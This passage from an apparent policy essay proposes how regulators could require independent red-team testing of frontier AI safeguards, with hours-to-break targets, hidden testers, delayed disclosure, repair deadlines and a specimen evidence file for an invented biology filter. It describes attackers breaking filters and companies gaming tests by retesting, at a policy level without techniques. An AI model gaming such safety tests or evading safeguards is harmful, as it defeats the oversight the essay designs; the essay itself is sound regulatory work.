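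A body that companies fund could hire good testers quickly, but it might not be able to make those companies fix problems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty to fix deficiencies. If the AI body could test its members but not discipline them, it would lack FINRA's most important power.

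Companies have reason to want clear rules. According to ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly holds up releases based on "unspecified criteria". Claims Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both considered the government's interventions this summer excessive for the safety problems involved. A published pass mark would have given them a specific standard to meet or dispute. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) even supports compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released.

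### Who sets the target and who has to prove it

A company that sets its own target can always choose one it will meet. ARI wants the federal government to hold published frameworks to minimum standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests safeguards and could gain work from such a law, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

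The Minimal Standard from Timm and colleagues could serve as a minimum requirement, since a regulator could check it with little effort and add methods as they became public. Beyond that, the regulator could set a target for how many hours of skilled attack each safeguard should withstand and specify the attacker, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Any number would be partly arbitrary at first, but the regulator could adjust it as results came in, which is harder to do with a word like "robust".

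Some critics object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the public. Companies can release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and the few people trying to show this depend on the companies for access. This is a fair description of most testing today. Compulsory tests would not change it if a company could fail them and release the model anyway.

The law would have to make passing a safeguard test a condition of releasing a model. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes something similar, a ban on activities such as training very large models unless the developer submits to supervision. American drug law is a precedent, having required companies since 1962 to prove that a new drug works before selling it. AI developers could be required to prove that a particular safeguard meets a particular target, but not that the model is absolutely safe,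 which no test could show.

A looser duty might change little. In September, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If a list of safeguards counted as proof, companies could answer with the documents they already publish.

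### Who attacks and what they attack

Testers should face the same safeguard settings as customers, in every product that runs the model. Airport security testers do this by posing as passengers. AI testers could open ordinary accounts without telling the safeguards team, so that the team could not prepare a stricter filter for the test. One or two people at the company would have to know, as in a test of a bank's security, so that nobody reported the testers to the police.

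The regulator, not the company, should choose who tries to break the safeguard. It could choose research centres that take no funding from developers, and the company could still pay for the tests through a fee to the regulator. Elon Musk has suggested that rival AI companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skills and no reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a fault, and a company would be reluctant to show them its logs. Research centres without developer funding have neither problem.

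Companies may tune their safeguards to pass the specific tests they expect. Keeping some attacks secret and changing the testers each time, as in purple-team testing, would partly address this.

A shortage of skilled testers is a more serious difficulty, but the work would not require many people. If ten companies each tested four safeguards twice a year, with 600 hours of attack per test, the attacks would take 48,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 27 people. Retests, travel and report-writing might double that figure. Few people can do this work well today, so a regulator could begin with biology and cyber filters and add other safeguards as it trained more testers.

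The financial burden of testing depends on the size of the company. At $200 an hour, a 600-hour test costs $120,000. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI in three years would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up might have to give up a researcher to pay for it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with spending thresholds, which let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape, according to a press release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

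Thresholds can miss dangerous models released by small developers, especially as training becomes more efficient. The July text would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. A cheaper duty could cover small developers with dangerous models. FAR.AI's random searches of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost about $5,000 or less in API fees, so even a start-up could afford to check the minimum standard.

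### What companies may keep secret

Published results, even bare figures, can help attackers. A criminal who sees "30 hours" for one product and "300 hours" for another can tell which is the better target.

Delaying publication would address most of this problem. The regulator would get the full results immediately. The public would get the hours of testing, the number of times testers broke the safeguard and the retest result after the company had fixed the fault. If the company couldn't fix it in time, the regulator could restrict the product instead of publicizing the weakness.

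Complete secrecy is worse. Outsiders learned how slowly the airport agency was dealing with its nine vulnerabilities only when auditors wrote about it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials who thought one too broad could ask for a review within 30 days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would also have evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The same rule should apply to gaps in the test. If nobody attacked the voice mode, readers need to know, and disclosing this would be of little use to a criminal, who can try the voice mode in a few minutes.

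### Repairs and new versions

A deadline for responding to a finding is useful, but the regulator would also need a deadline for repairing the fault, because a company can respond on time and make the repair a year later. The regulator would need to restrict the product if the company missed the repair deadline. It would also need to have the repair retested by someone other than the engineers who made it.

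Tests also lag behind releases. In a US bank examination, planning alone can take a couple of months (PwC, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so examiners working at that pace would barely have started on the first model when the second arrived. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, though the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

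One answer is to keep testers on call and split the test into two stages. Six testers can spend 240 hours attacking the safeguard in a working week. If they found no break, the result would support an average of at least 80 hours per break (240 ÷ 3), and the regulator could allow a limited release while they completed the full 600 hours. The company would have to wait a week and accept that later testing might reveal a fault in a model already on sale.

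A company that adjusts its filter every day can't repeat the full test each time, but it could rerun a fixed set of old attacks after each change and call the testers back if more of the attacks succeeded. It would repeat the full test after a new model, a new product, a serious incident or a credible report that someone had broken the safeguard, and at least every six months. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar trigger, under which an assessor who concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds has seven days to report it.

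*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would also help in emergencies, because examiners would already have access and know the systems. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site at OpenAI and could not query the model involved.

### A specimen evidence file

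The file below is for an invented company's biology filter. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Skilled attackers need at least 200 hours on average to find a break, shown with 95% confidence |
| What counts as a break | One method that gets useful answers to at least six of ten sealed requests |
| System | Chat app, API and coding assistant, with production settings and account bans on; version numbers attached |
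| Attackers | Six specialists chosen by the regulator, using ordinary accounts |
| First test, March | 600 hours; two breaks, one of which worked only in the coding assistant |
| Repair | Finished in 25 days; the deadline was 30 |
| Retest, May | Both old methods failed; six new specialists found no break in 600 hours |
| Effect on harmless users | The filter blocked 3% of 2,000 harmless biology questions before the repair and 4% after it |
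| Daily operation | An auditor sampled 60 alerts from six months; staff had reviewed 51 within a day, against a target of 57 |
| Left out | Voice mode, the version for vetted researchers, and theft of the model's weights |
| Expiry | 30 November, or earlier if the company changes the model or another trigger occurs |

In March the testers found two breaks in 600 hours, an average of one per 300 hours. This was better than the target of 200, but the company failed because it had to show that the filter's true average was at least 200 hours, and the result could have been luck. A system that averaged only 95 hours per break would still produce two or fewer breaks in 600 hours about 5% of the time. If the regulator had instead had to prove that the filter fell short of 200 hours, the company would have passed with the same result.

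The May result just meets the target, since 600 hours in which no attacker broke the safeguard supports an average of at least 200 hours per break. As with any such test, the result applies only to attackers like the ones who took part.

The company could reasonably complain that the test is harsh. A filter that takes 600 hours to break on average would pass a 600-hour test that allows no breaks only 37% of the time. A longer test would be fairer, provided the regulator fixed its length in advance. A 950-hour test that allows at most one break would support the same 200-hour target, and the filter would pass it about 53% of the time. The extra 350 hours would cost $70,000, which a large company might gladly pay to avoid an undeserved failure.

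A company could also cheat by repeating the test until its filter passes. A filter that falls just short of 200 hours has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so over ten attempts it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The file therefore has to include every attempt, including any the company abandoned.

The company's filter passed, but the company missed its target for reviewing alerts, so it would have to hire more reviewers or reduce false alarms and then submit a new sample. An auditor can't check the new sample within a week, because it has to come from a period after the change. Until then, the regulator might accept the filter result but not let the company count prompt human review as a second layer of protection.

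The public version of the file would withhold the sealed requests, the two successful methods and the filter's rules, but it could include every entry in the table. Of the three omissions the table lists, the model version for vetted researchers is probably the most urgent, because an attacker who took over a researcher's account would not have to beat the filter that the twelve specialists tested. That model version needs its own file, with a target for how hard it should be to steal an account or get one under a false identity.
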